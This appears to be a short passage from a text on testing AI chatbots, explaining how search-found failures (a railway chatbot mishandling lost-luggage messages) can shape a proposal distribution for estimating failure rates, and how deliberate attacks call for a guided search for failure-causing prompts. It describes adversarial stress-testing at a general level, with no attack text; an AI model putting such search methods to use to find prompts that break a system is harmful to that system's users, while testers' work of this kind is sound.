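
An ordinary search can still help estimate the failure probability if the tester uses it to design a proposal distribution. Once a search has found that the railway chatbot fails on messages about lost luggage, the tester can measure how common such messages are and give them a larger share of the tests. The tester can then estimate the failure probability from fresh draws, leaving out the search's own tests.

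How often a failure occurs in ordinary use matters less for deliberate attacks, because attackers don't draw their messages from D. For these attacks, the tester needs to know whether a prompt that causes the failure exists and how much effort it takes to find. A guided search provides direct evidence on both.
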